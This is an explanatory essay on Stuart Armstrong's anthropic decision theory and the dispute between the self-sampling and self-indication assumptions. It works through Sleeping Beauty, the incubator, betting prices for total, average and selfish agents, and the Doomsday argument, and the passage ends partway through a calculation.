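# Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and the dispute between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

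## What do halfers and thirders disagree about, and what did Armstrong propose instead?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists in it, or exists at a particular place and time. We could only have come into existence on a planet that supports life, so the fact that ours does is poor evidence that such planets are common. Philosophers have tried to turn this kind of reasoning into exact rules of probability, but the two best-known rules contradict each other. The conflict is clearest when an agent may be one of several identical copies and cannot tell which.

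In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a theory of the same name, usually abbreviated ADT. It works out what such an agent should do, given what it wants, without settling the disputed probabilities. Armstrong later revised the paper as *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), and "Armstrong" without a date below refers to that version.

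### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Most of the argument has been about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they do not wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. Each time she wakes, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and the researchers ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Halfers think she should answer 1/2, and thirders think she should answer 1/3.

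The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which a machine, the incubator, creates one person on heads and two identical people, in separate but identical rooms, on tails. The arithmetic is the same as before, with rooms in place of days, but nobody exists beforehand to form a view of the coin or make a plan for the people to come. The simplest halfer argument and Armstrong's simplest derivation both start from what Beauty thinks on Sunday, so both need something extra to apply to the incubator.

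### How each side gets its number

On Sunday Beauty thinks heads and tails equally likely, and she is certain that she will wake up. When she does wake, nothing has happened that she did not expect, so, the halfer says, she has no reason to change her mind. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) makes a general rule of this. Keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in it. Heads therefore stays at 1/2. If the coin fell heads, today must be Monday; if it fell tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. So the probability that today is Monday is

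1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Thirders divide probability equally among the three wakings Beauty might be experiencing: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. Seen from outside, each has a 1/2 chance of happening, and they feel exactly alike to Beauty, so each gets 1/3. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3, since only one of the wakings follows heads, and the probability that it is Monday is 2/3. This reasoning follows the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from all *possible* observers, weighted by the probability of the worlds they live in.

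Halfers and thirders reach different probabilities because they disagree about whether "I am awake now" is new information for Beauty. Thirders treat it as evidence for worlds with more wakings, while halfers say she already knew she would wake in any case.

The two sides disagree again if someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Her probability for heads then rises to 2/3 under SSA (1/2 divided by 3/4) and to 1/2 under SIA (1/3 divided by 2/3). Elga, a thirder, thought this counted against the halfers. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, and it seems odd for Beauty to be two-thirds confident that a fair coin nobody has yet tossed will land heads. David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, accepted the 2/3 and remained a halfer.

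Armstrong points out that repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how one counts correct guesses. A million runs of the incubator would create about 1.5 million people, a million of them after tails. If everyone guesses tails, two-thirds of the people are right, which fits the thirder's answer. An equally accurate method is to score each run separately, by the share of its people who guessed correctly. Guessing tails then does no better than guessing heads, which fits the halfer's answer.

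Each rule also has awkward consequences elsewhere. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, found the arguments for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty conclusive, and he liked what SIA does to the Doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end soon. SIA cancels that inference. But it also seems to vindicate the "presumptuous philosopher", who is all but certain that the universe is the larger of two candidates simply because it would hold more observers. Rejecting SIA deals with the philosopher and, in Neal's view, gets Beauty and Doomsday wrong. (Neal follows Bostrom's older usage and writes "SSA+SIA" for what Armstrong calls SIA.)

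### Whom to count

SSA has a difficulty that SIA avoids, because its answers depend on the reference class, the pool from which the random pick is made. In Sleeping Beauty, the halfer gets 1/2 by limiting this class to Beauty's own wakings in the experiment, and a wider class gives a different answer.

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics: different probabilities, different questions*, works through an example. A powerful being builds a tunnel and tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in the tunnel, on tails 99. Another N people live outside the tunnel in either case. You wake up inside; how likely is heads? If the reference class takes in everybody, a random pick lands in the tunnel with probability 1/(N + 1) in the heads world and 99/(N + 99) in the tails world. The two worlds started out equally likely, so the SSA probability of heads is

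(N + 99) / (100N + 198).

With nobody outside, this is 1/2. It falls to about 34 per cent with one outsider and about 2 per cent with a hundred, and approaches 1 per cent as N grows. Only the number of bystanders who count as observers of the relevant sort changes, and it is hard to see why that should affect the probability of a coin toss. In Sleeping Beauty, the same effect lowers the halfer's answer from 1/2 towards 1/3.

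Under SIA, the number of bystanders, N, does not affect the probability of heads. The heads world gets a weight proportional to its N + 1 observers, and a random one of them has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being in the tunnel, so the product is 1 for any N. The same calculation gives 99 for the tails world. Heads therefore has probability 1/100 under any reference class that includes the people in the tunnel.

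A halfer might instead use the narrowest possible reference class, the people whose experiences match one's own exactly. Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning, conditions on everything one has observed, however trivial, and Armstrong (2021) shows that this amounts to SSA with that narrow class. But the class shrinks as its members observe different things. While all 99 people in the tunnel have had identical experiences, the probability of heads is 1/2. Once each has noticed a different scratch on the wall, it falls close to 1/100, although the scratches have nothing to do with the coin.

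### From a probability to a price

Even if halfers and thirders agreed on the probability of tails, Beauty would still not know how to bet. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and that she wants to maximise the total her wakings earn. The highest price she will pay, the coupon price, depends on her probability for tails and on whether she counts one purchase or two.

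Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its own act causes. Beauty's choice on one day does not cause her choice on the other, so she treats that other choice as fixed, whatever it is, and considers only the coupon in front of her.

Evidential decision theorists also let an agent treat its own act as evidence. If Beauty buys a coupon, she can be practically sure that her other self, reasoning in the same way from the same information, also buys one. She therefore counts both coupons in the tails world.

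At a price of £x, a thirder who reasons causally expects to gain 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, or 2/3 − x, so she will pay up to £2/3. A halfer who reasons evidentially expects to gain 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1 − 3x/2, so she will also pay up to £2/3. The other pairings can be worked out in the same way.

| | Causal: counts one coupon | Evidential: counts both on tails |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
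| SIA (tails 2/3) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

People can thus behave identically despite holding opposite views about the coin, or differently despite agreeing about it. In his 2011 text, Armstrong gives this as a reason to start with decisions rather than probabilities, and he later made it part of his case against anthropic probabilities.

### Choosing without the disputed probabilities

The idea of skipping the probabilities was ten years old by then. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a mailing-list post from February 2001, the computer engineer Wei Dai complained that choosing a reference class was a serious problem and suggested doing without one. He imagined an oracle, a machine with no consciousness that answers questions to serve some goal. Before answering, it finds every instance of itself facing the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all of them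 gave it, then picks the answer with the best results. Dai thought a person betting on a coin could do the same without asking how probable heads was.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the procedure still needs to weight the different observers, and that this weighting acts as a probability. He added that decision theory is for getting what one wants, while anthropic reasoning is for finding something out. Dai replied that without a decision theory nothing constrains belief: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." Armstrong's version can answer the first objection because the coin's ordinary odds supply the weights. Critics have continued to raise the second objection against the theory.

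In 2009, Dai proposed updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it carries out the plan that was best before it learned its situation, even if what it has since learned makes another act look better. On waking, Beauty would do whatever she would have told herself on Sunday to do, whether or not she left instructions. ADT applies this view to copies. When Armstrong's work appeared, Dai asked him to cite the 2001 post, and in the 2011 paper Armstrong thanks Dai, among others, for direct and indirect help.

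That paper came out as a preprint in October 2011. Armstrong explained it the following month in six posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), the post on selfish agents and average utilitarians, is dated 4 November. Next came a report for the institute, *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, which Armstrong dates to 2012 and one library catalogue to 2016. In it he complained that writers on the subject overrate anthropic probabilities and neglect, among other things, whether copies regard themselves as acting together. He returned to selfish agents in an October 2014 post, and the September 2017 revision of the paper differs from the 2011 text on that point. In March 2021 he collected the posts as *Anthropic Decision Theory* (2021), and the essay with the tunnel appeared that May.

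The proposal uses only what both camps already accept. Halfers and thirders agree that, judged from outside, a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing tails; Armstrong calls this the non-anthropic probability. They can agree on what Beauty wants. They also agree that identical copies in identical circumstances will choose alike, so that a world in which one buys and the other refuses is not a real possibility. Decisions tied together in this way are linked decisions. For identical copies, the rule is to choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of

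Σ P(w) × U(w, a),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, P(w) is the non-anthropic probability of a world, and U(w, a) is how much the agent values what happens there if every copy does *a*. Armstrong's full definition also covers agents who are not identical but whose decisions are still linked.

The formula contains no probability that today is Monday or that *I* am in the tails world, and it uses no reference class. The 1/2 for tails is the probability that a bystander who had never heard of Beauty would give, and waking up does not change it, so using it does not make Armstrong a halfer. The second waking enters the sum through U, as a second set of gains or losses. Counting both copies' choices looks like evidential decision theory, and Armstrong grants that a causal decision theorist could object to this. He answers that even causal decision theorists would want other people,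 and future copies of themselves, to choose this way.

People who accept everything else can still disagree about the utility function U. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. If each person in the incubator gains £1 when the coin lands tails, the tails world is £2 better off on the total view and £1 better off on the average view. A total and an average utilitarian can therefore agree about the coin and the copies but price the coupon differently.

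## How do an agent's preferences make it bet like a halfer or a thirder?

The probability of tails is fixed at 1/2 and Beauty's copies must all make the same choice, so the price she will pay for a coupon depends only on what she wants. This price is easiest to work out when all her copies want the same thing. Armstrong derives it in these cases from two principles that he thinks a sensible agent would accept whatever it believed about the coin.

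### Planning on Sunday

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong calls one of these principles anthropic diachronic consistency. It says that an agent can commit its later selves to a course of action, and they will carry it out unless they have forgotten it or their preferences have changed. An agent that broke this rule would be easy to exploit. If its preferences are going to change predictably, a trader can make a deal with it before the change and profit by reversing the deal afterwards.

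Beauty meets both conditions. The drug erases her memory of Monday but not of Sunday, and a night's sleep does not change what she cares about. So she can choose a price on Sunday, when she knows what day it is and nobody disputes the odds, and keep to it each time she wakes.

A reader of *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), one of Armstrong's forum posts, objected that Beauty knows something when she wakes that she did not know on Sunday. The reader treated "today" as a random pick from all the days anyone ever lives. Because Beauty wakes twice if the coin fell tails and once if it fell heads, such a pick is about twice as likely to land on one of her wakings under tails. It is no more likely to land on her Sunday. If waking gives her new information in this way, she may have good reason to change her mind about how the coin fell.

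Armstrong replied by applying the principle to conditional decisions, which are plans that assign an action to each thing the agent might learn. On Sunday, Beauty can already decide what to do if she finds herself awake and unsure of the day. When that happens, she has learned only what her plan allowed for. She can therefore settle on a price without deciding whether waking is informative.

### Copies with no Sunday

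The people in the incubator could not plan in advance, as Beauty does on Sunday. Armstrong covers this case with a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which the way a decision problem came about makes no difference to what the agents in it should do. If the occupants had instead had an ancestor, whom the machine moved into one room on heads and copied into two on tails, she would have planned just as Beauty does, and her successors would have kept to the plan. The real occupants face the same choice with the same information and preferences, so they should choose the same price.

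In support, Armstrong imagines offering to tell an occupant, for a fee, whether she ever had a past self who thought about the problem. Neither answer would help her decide about the coupon, so it seems she should not pay.

Armstrong's 2011 posts reached the same result by assuming that one more identical agent, watching from outside, would never pay to change what the others do. He admitted that some readers would find this too strong, because it assumes that adding or removing a copy is harmless. He also offered an assumption he considered equivalent, that identical agents with the same goals decide as if a single agent controlled them all.

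Someone might have the same doubt about the later principle, because the imaginary ancestor was certain to exist, while the second occupant exists only if the coin fell tails. Halfers and thirders, the two main camps, have little reason to object, since they normally give the same answers for the incubator as for Sleeping Beauty.

### Working out the prices

The first case is a non-indexical agent, which cares only about a cause and not about anyone's welfare, including its own. The cause can be good or bad; Armstrong's examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning kittens. He assumes that each extra pound helps the cause as much as the last.

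Let the coupon cost £x. On heads, the agent buys one coupon and the cause loses x. On tails, it buys two, each bringing in 1 − x. The plan breaks even when

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 0,

which gives x = 2/3. The agent therefore pays up to £2/3, like someone who thinks tails twice as likely as heads, although the calculation gives tails a probability of 1/2.

Total utilitarians pay the same price for a different reason. They value the money for the welfare it brings to whoever receives it, and on tails two people receive it. (A thorough altruist would also care about the coupon seller, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine sell them.) Beauty doesn't have to be altruistic towards everyone to pay this price. She may want a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, as long as she doesn't mind which of her copies gets it.

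An average utilitarian who counts only the copies adds up the two gains on tails and divides by two. The break-even condition becomes

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 0,

so the coupon price is £1/2. At 60p, a total utilitarian expects to gain 10p from the plan of buying, and an average utilitarian expects to lose 10p.

Averaging is more natural in the incubator, where the copies are separate people, than in Sleeping Beauty, where it means averaging over two days of one woman's life. In 2011, Armstrong suggested a case in which averaging might make sense for Beauty. She takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once and wakes for good a week later. Because of the drug, she remembers only one of the two treats she gets if the coin lands tails. If she values the memory of pleasure, the second treat adds nothing.

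Total utilitarians bet like thirders because doubling a probability has the same effect on a bet as doubling the stakes. SIA gives the tails world extra weight, while the total utilitarian leaves the probability alone and counts two payoffs. If the machine made N people on tails, the total utilitarian's price would be N/(N + 1), which is also the SIA probability of tails. The average utilitarian's price would stay at 1/2, the same as the halfer's.

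The Sunday plan also shows that some of the earlier combinations of probability and decision theory lead to bad choices, at least for an agent devoted to a cause. A thirder who reasons evidentially will pay up to 80p for a coupon. But if the coupons cost 75p, Beauty can calculate on Sunday that buying them will lose her cause 12.5p on average, so she would give something up to stop her later selves from buying. A halfer who reasons causally will refuse coupons at 60p, even though on Sunday she would want her later selves to buy them. A thirder who reasons causally, however, follows the Sunday plan exactly.

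Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for matches of this kind in other problems. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will not take a second, smaller prize. Causal decision theorists normally take both, since the box is already full or empty, but the best plan beforehand is to take only the closed box. A player who thinks she may be in the predictor's simulation, where her choice determines what goes into the real box, can have a causal reason to follow that plan. Suitable beliefs about where one is can thus partly replace the planning that Armstrong relies on.

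### Adding strangers to the average

Average utilitarians do not usually limit their concern to copies of themselves. Suppose Beauty also cares about Ω other people, who exist however the coin lands and whom the bet does not affect. She now divides by 1 + Ω people on heads and by 2 + Ω on tails, and breaks even when

1/2 × 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) − 1/2 × x/(1 + Ω) = 0.

Solving for x gives a coupon price of

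2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω).

With no outsiders, this price is 1/2. One outsider raises it to 4/7, or about 57p, and ten raise it to about 65p. As Ω grows, the price approaches 2/3, because one extra person hardly changes the size of a large population. The average utilitarian then divides total utility by almost the same number in both worlds, and so comes to bet like a total utilitarian.

Under SSA, adding bystanders to the reference class likewise moves the halfer's answer towards the thirder's, as the tunnel example showed. Armstrong calls the two effects closely analogous, and here they agree exactly. If the reference class contains the Ω outsiders, a random member is one of the machine's creations with probability 1/(1 + Ω) on heads and 2/(2 + Ω) on tails. Someone who finds herself in one of the rooms therefore assigns tails an SSA probability of 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), the same expression as the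 price.

The match helps Armstrong's case, because it is easier to accept that outsiders affect a coupon's price than that they affect a probability. People differ in whom they care about, so it's no surprise that they bet differently. Even so, an average utilitarian has to accept that a coupon's worth depends on the existence of distant strangers whom the bet cannot affect. Armstrong treats this as a difficulty for average utilitarianism, and his theory doesn't remove it.

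### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is the best-known attempt to draw a practical conclusion from SSA. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) presents it using birth ranks, which number humans in order of birth, and assumes that humans are the only observers. If n humans will ever live, a human picked at random has a 1/n chance of having any given rank.

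Armstrong's later post *Solving the Doomsday argument* puts the number of people born so far at about 108.5 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two seem equally likely before we consider our own birth rank. A rank near 108.5 billion is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, so SSA raises the probability of that total from 1/2 to about 99.9 per cent. SIA first gives the larger total a thousand times the weight because it contains a thousand times as many observers. This cancels the effect of birth rank, so the probability stays at 1/2.

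The equal starting odds are open to challenge because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out in 2024, we have much other information, such as that exponential population growth will soon stop, and it is hard to tell how it all adds up. He prefers an example in which a device will either kill everyone or secure humanity's survival for millions of years, depending on whether a certain digit of a physical constant is even or odd.

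Armstrong also stipulates the odds, but he asks about a choice between two coupons. Event X has probability p and ensures that humanity survives. Event Y has the same probability and is independent of X. One coupon pays £1 if X happens, and the other £1 if Y happens. Ω now stands for the number of humans who will ever live if X happens, and ω for the smaller number if it does not.

An average utilitarian divides the pound by the total population. The X coupon pays only when that population is large, so it is worth p/Ω to her. The Y coupon may pay in either case and is worth

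p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

If p = 1/2, ω = 1 and Ω = 10, the X coupon is worth 0.05 and the Y coupon 0.275, more than five times as much. A total utilitarian values each at 0.5.

The average utilitarian looks as if she expects doom. In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), Armstrong calculates how strongly. Suppose an onlooker mistakes her for a total utilitarian and works out her beliefs from her bets. Her probability of survival will seem to be

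(p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω],

or 1/11 in the example, although she believes it is 1/2. Her bets on events unrelated to survival will look perfectly ordinary. SSA, too, gives 1/11 to someone who starts at 1/2 and then learns that she is the first human, so her betting reproduces the Doomsday argument exactly.

Armstrong regards this as a quirk of averaging, not as evidence of increased danger. An earlier post, *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory* (2015), supports this view with an example that involves no copies and no uncertainty about who one is. Each generation can consume a resource or leave it for the next, which will get r times as much good from it if humanity survives that long. The chance of survival is p, and each generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q. A total utilitarian saves the resource if pr is greater than 1. An average utilitarian saves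 it only if pr/q is greater than 1, because the later benefit is spread over more people. With p = 0.8, q = 1.2 and r = 1.4, the total utilitarian saves the resource and the average utilitarian uses it up, even though both know the true risk.

A reader of the 2017 post asked whether we should nevertheless behave as if the danger were greater, for example by investing in defences or starting to party. Armstrong answered that a consistent average utilitarian should and a total utilitarian should not. The reasoning in his own 2015 post implies that this is too simple, because whether an average utilitarian wants to prevent extinction depends mainly on how happy future people would be. If she expects them to be happier than we are, she may work hard for humanity's survival and still prefer the Y coupon. Her choice of coupon shows that she values a pound less in a crowded world, not that she fears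 or wants an empty one.

Total utilitarians can also appear pessimistic. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that SIA supports its own Doomsday argument. Something, often called the Great Filter, seems to stop the universe from filling up with life, and it may lie in our evolutionary past or in our future. If it lies ahead, many civilisations have probably reached our stage, so SIA makes a future filter more likely because it favours worlds with many observers like us.

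In Armstrong's version, the filter is equally likely to be late or early. A late filter leaves Ω civilisations at our stage, and an early one leaves only ours. Each civilisation can pay for protection that is useful only against a late filter. A total utilitarian who treats the civilisations' decisions as linked counts Ω useful payments if the filter is late and one wasted payment if it is early. She therefore spends as if the probability of a late filter were Ω/(Ω + 1), or 99 per cent with 99 civilisations, while still believing it to be 1/2.

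These examples show that an agent can act as the Doomsday argument recommends without believing its conclusion. They cannot show that the conclusion is false, because Armstrong puts the non-anthropic probability of survival into the calculation and does not update it on birth rank. *Solving the Doomsday argument* attempts a more direct refutation. It argues that, across many runs of history, half of the people with our birth rank live in worlds that end early. To get the SSA answer, one must instead pick a world and then a random person in it, as a time traveller might, and ask how often those picked who have our rank come from a small world. Armstrong thinks this is generally not what people mean to ask. A defender of SSA can reply that the two sides disagree about which way of counting is right.

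Not all critics of the original doomsday argument reject this style of reasoning. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen thinks that argument has a crucial flaw, but defends another anthropic argument for human extinction within a few hundred years, based on assumptions about our own period of history.

### Agents who are only partly alike

So far the copies have been identical and have known it. Real agents who face similar choices usually differ a little, so they aren't guaranteed to decide alike. Armstrong's answer begins with a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing in it leads both agents to make decisions that fit it.

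In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two similar players believe they will choose alike, each compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates, so the belief comes true. If they believe they will choose differently, each compares defecting against a cooperator with cooperating against a defector, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

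In its general form, ADT requires an agent to adopt a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. Given that linking, the agent chooses by the same rule as before. It will not cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld extends similar reasoning to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe. He argues that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for ours.

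Armstrong's example again uses the non-indexical Beauties, but each now has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing a coupon at 5p above its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. She gets nothing from the other's enjoyment of it.

At a price of 60p, a Beauty who considers only her own coupon expects to lose 10p, or 5p if she likes the colour, so she refuses. If both Beauties assume that they will make the same choice, each counts two purchases if the coin lands tails and expects to gain 10p, or 15p if she likes the colour. Both then buy, so their assumption is correct and their shared cause is better off.

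At 69p, relying on the same assumption, that the two Beauties will choose alike, can make it false. A Beauty who is indifferent to the colour expects to lose 3.5p and refuses, while one who likes the colour expects to gain 1.5p and buys. If they drop the assumption, each thinks only of her own coupon and both refuse, so they act alike only because neither relied on it. Armstrong therefore restricts the assumption to prices below £2/3 or more than 5p above it, where relying on it always makes it true. He would like to cover the prices in between but leaves open how to do it.

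Several linkings may be self-confirming, which is part of the trouble. Even causal decision theory can be described as adopting one, in which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent. Other linkings often leave everyone better off, but there may be no single one that everyone prefers. In the coupon example, a Beauty who likes the colour may want a different linking from one who doesn't, and it matters whether they agree on one before or after learning their tastes. Identical agents avoid this problem, since neither can expect to gain from the other's loss when both follow the same strategy. Agents who differ must negotiate how to divide the benefits of cooperating.

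Armstrong assumes that the agents already agree on one way to divide the gains, so he does not solve that negotiation. He says that the theory is incomplete without an agreed division. He thinks his principles about identical copies have a strong claim to be normative, that is, to state how a rational agent ought to choose, but he makes no such claim for the extension because it depends on this assumption.

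## What should a selfish agent do?

The agents considered so far share their goals with their copies, but selfish agents do not. Suppose the incubator makes two people after tails, and each cares only about getting money for herself. Both would describe their goal as "a pound for me", but "me" refers to a different person in each case, so a pound given to one has no value to the other.

Armstrong's two principles don't determine a price for selfish people. An agent can commit its later selves to a plan only if they still want the same things, and selfish copies may not. In an example of Dai's, a machine is about to copy an egoist, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Beforehand the egoist prefers the two units, since both copies are future selves, but the copy who makes the choice prefers the one. The same problem arises for Beauty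 if she is a hedonist who on Monday would give up nothing for Tuesday. The incubator case has no Sunday on which to make a plan, so Armstrong used his second principle, irrelevant outside details, to imagine a common ancestor who could make one. But an ancestor cannot plan for successors who want different things.

### Borrowing the average utilitarian's price

In 2011 Armstrong filled the gap with a third principle, which he called isomorphic decisions and later renamed irrelevant inside details. It applies to two decision problems that have the same possible worlds with the same probabilities, and the same number of agents in each world facing the same choices. If the same linked decisions are possible in both problems, and each linked decision gives the agents the same utility in both, then the agents should decide alike, even if their reasons for valuing the outcomes differ.

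A selfish occupant who buys a coupon for £x loses £x on heads and gains £(1 − x) on tails. Her copy buys one too, but she doesn't care about that. An average utilitarian has the same two payoffs, so the selfish occupant should also pay £1/2.

Armstrong also reached this price using a character he called Sleeping Anti-Beauty, who wants money for herself but hates her copy, so she counts each pound the copy gains as a pound lost. After tails the two gains cancel, whatever the price, and after heads she loses x. Her expected value is therefore −x/2, and she will pay nothing for the coupon. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* models a selfish Beauty as an even mixture of Anti-Beauty and a Beauty who wants both copies to gain, whose expected value is 1 − 3x/2. Their opposite attitudes to the copy cancel, leaving the selfish Beauty with an interest only in her own money. The average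 of the two expected values is 1/2 − x, which again gives £1/2.

A reader called Manfred showed that the third principle, as Armstrong first worded it, was too broad. Manfred's example adds a second coin toss to the incubator. The machine makes one person after two heads, nobody after heads then tails, and one person after either result that begins with tails. An occupant still loses x if the first coin fell heads and gains 1 − x if it fell tails. Yet an average utilitarian will now pay £2/3, because two of the three inhabited worlds are tails worlds and all three are equally likely. Armstrong responded by requiring the two problems to have the same worlds, with the same number of people in each. That excludes Manfred's example, but it is not obvious why a selfish person should care whether two people share a world or live in separate ones.

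### Finding out which room she is in

Dai raised a more damaging objection. An occupant who knows she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands, is offered a ticket that pays £1 on heads. If she buys it for £x, she gains £(1 − x) on heads and loses £x on tails, so by the 2011 argument she should pay up to £1/2. But that argument also says she should pay up to £1/2 for the same ticket before she knows her room. Dai pointed out that someone who values the ticket at £1/2 in both situations can be made to lose money for certain.

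A bookmaker could sell every occupant a heads ticket for 50p, then reveal the room numbers and offer to buy the ticket back for 50p from anyone in Room 1. An occupant of Room 1 accepts and breaks even, while an occupant of Room 2 learns that the coin fell tails and that she has lost 50p. So far, no occupant can gain from the bets, and only an occupant of Room 2 can lose.

To make the loss certain, the bookmaker adds a side bet before revealing the rooms. The occupant will pay 10p if she turns out to be in Room 1 and receive 30p if she turns out to be in Room 2. By the reasoning that led to £1/2, this is a fair bet, because it costs her 10p on heads and brings in an average of 10p across the two rooms on tails. Altogether she now loses 10p in Room 1, however the coin fell, and 20p in Room 2. (At these prices she is indifferent to each trade, but an extra penny each time would make her keen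 to accept and still leave her worse off.)

Armstrong replied that telling a selfish Beauty her room changes what she wants as well as what she knows. Beforehand, she might be either of two people on tails, and only one of them would have to pay for the ticket. A commitment to buy it if she is in Room 1 therefore breaks even when

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/2 = 0,

which gives x = 2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, the whole loss on tails would be hers, and she wants to pay only £1/2. If she keeps to her commitment, she won't sell her ticket back for 50p, and the bookmaker's scheme fails. If she breaks it, Armstrong conceded, she may be open to exploitation.

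These two prices match the probabilities of heads under SSA and SIA once Beauty learns that it is Monday. A selfish Beauty who breaks her commitment therefore starts with the halfer's odds and ends with the thirder's, and the bookmaker profits from the switch.

Dai then tried a case with no copies. An experimenter takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin, then tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the remaining one the opposite. Nearly everyone would say that a selfish person who hears "heads" should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. Armstrong said that his theory gave the same answer, since at a ticket price of x dollars, an average utilitarian would count 99 people gaining 1 − x on heads against one person losing x on tails.

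But that calculation averages over all 100 people. Dai objected that Armstrong had got £1/2 in Room 1 by leaving out the person in Room 2, and that an average utilitarian who included her would have paid £2/3. Treating the new case the same way means averaging only over the people who heard "heads". Each of them gains 1 − x on heads, and on tails the one person who heard "heads" loses x, so the price falls to 50 cents. Someone who bets like this changes her odds only when her evidence rules out a world altogether, so she would never change them in a universe so large that everything happens somewhere.

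Armstrong provisionally answered that anyone who averages over such a restricted group must also account for how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when the coin did land heads. This adjustment restores the figure of 99 cents. It also means that a selfish person's price depends on more than the average gain of the people they might be, which was all the 2011 argument had used.

### Advice from a gnome

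In 2014 a LessWrong contributor writing as Beluga argued, in *anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, that selfish people should pay £2/3 for the coupon. Suppose each of the incubator's two cells contains a gnome before the coin toss. On tails, a person appears in each cell. On heads, a person appears in only one, and neither gnome knows in advance which. When someone appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and offers advice about the coupon.

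The gnome would exist either way, so it can use ordinary probability. It had a 1/2 chance of seeing a person if the coin fell heads and was certain to see one if it fell tails. Having seen one, it puts tails at 2/3 and recommends paying up to £2/3. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore this advice.

The gnome's reasoning needs more care when it advises an altruist. A gnome that raises its probability of tails to 2/3 and then counts both purchases will tell a total utilitarian to pay up to 80p, which is the mistake that evidential thirders make. It has ignored the possibility that its cell was empty, in which case it would still have cared about the person next door, who would have followed the same advice and lost money. A gnome advising a selfish person doesn't care about the neighbour, so an empty cell adds nothing to its calculation.

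Armstrong doubted that the gnomes left the problem unchanged. He argued that if the machine supplied gnomes only for occupied cells, they would recommend £1/2. If a gnome in an empty cell hated the person next door, the gnomes would recommend any price below £1, because a loss on heads would please that gnome as much as it hurt the other. Beluga answered that a selfish person should listen to a gnome only if it shares her goals when she exists and is indifferent when she does not. This reply clarified the disagreement. The gnome in the empty cell matters because it represents the selfish person's attitude to a world in which the machine never made her, and nobody had specified that attitude.

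### Two ways to be selfish

Another contributor, lackofcheese, restated Beluga's argument without the gnomes, as a sum over possible worlds. Armstrong accepted it in a post of October 2014, but he thought an equally good argument led back to £1/2. He concluded that "selfish" could refer to either of two utility functions, which he called thirder-selfish and halfer-selfish. A thirder-selfish agent is indifferent to any world that does not contain it. A halfer-selfish agent values whichever copy exists. If the machine makes only one person, and that person has exactly the same body, thoughts and feelings as the agent would have had, the halfer-selfish agent does not care which of the two exists.

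*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* adopts this distinction and calls the halfer-selfish agent psychologically selfish. The calculation is for one of the two people the machine might create. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create her or the other person. If everyone buys the coupon for £x, the outcomes are worth the following to her.

| World | Probability | Thirder-selfish | Halfer-selfish |
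|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the machine makes her | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, and the machine makes the other person | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, and the machine makes both | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

For the thirder-selfish agent, the expected value is

1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

so she pays up to £2/3. For the halfer-selfish agent it is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

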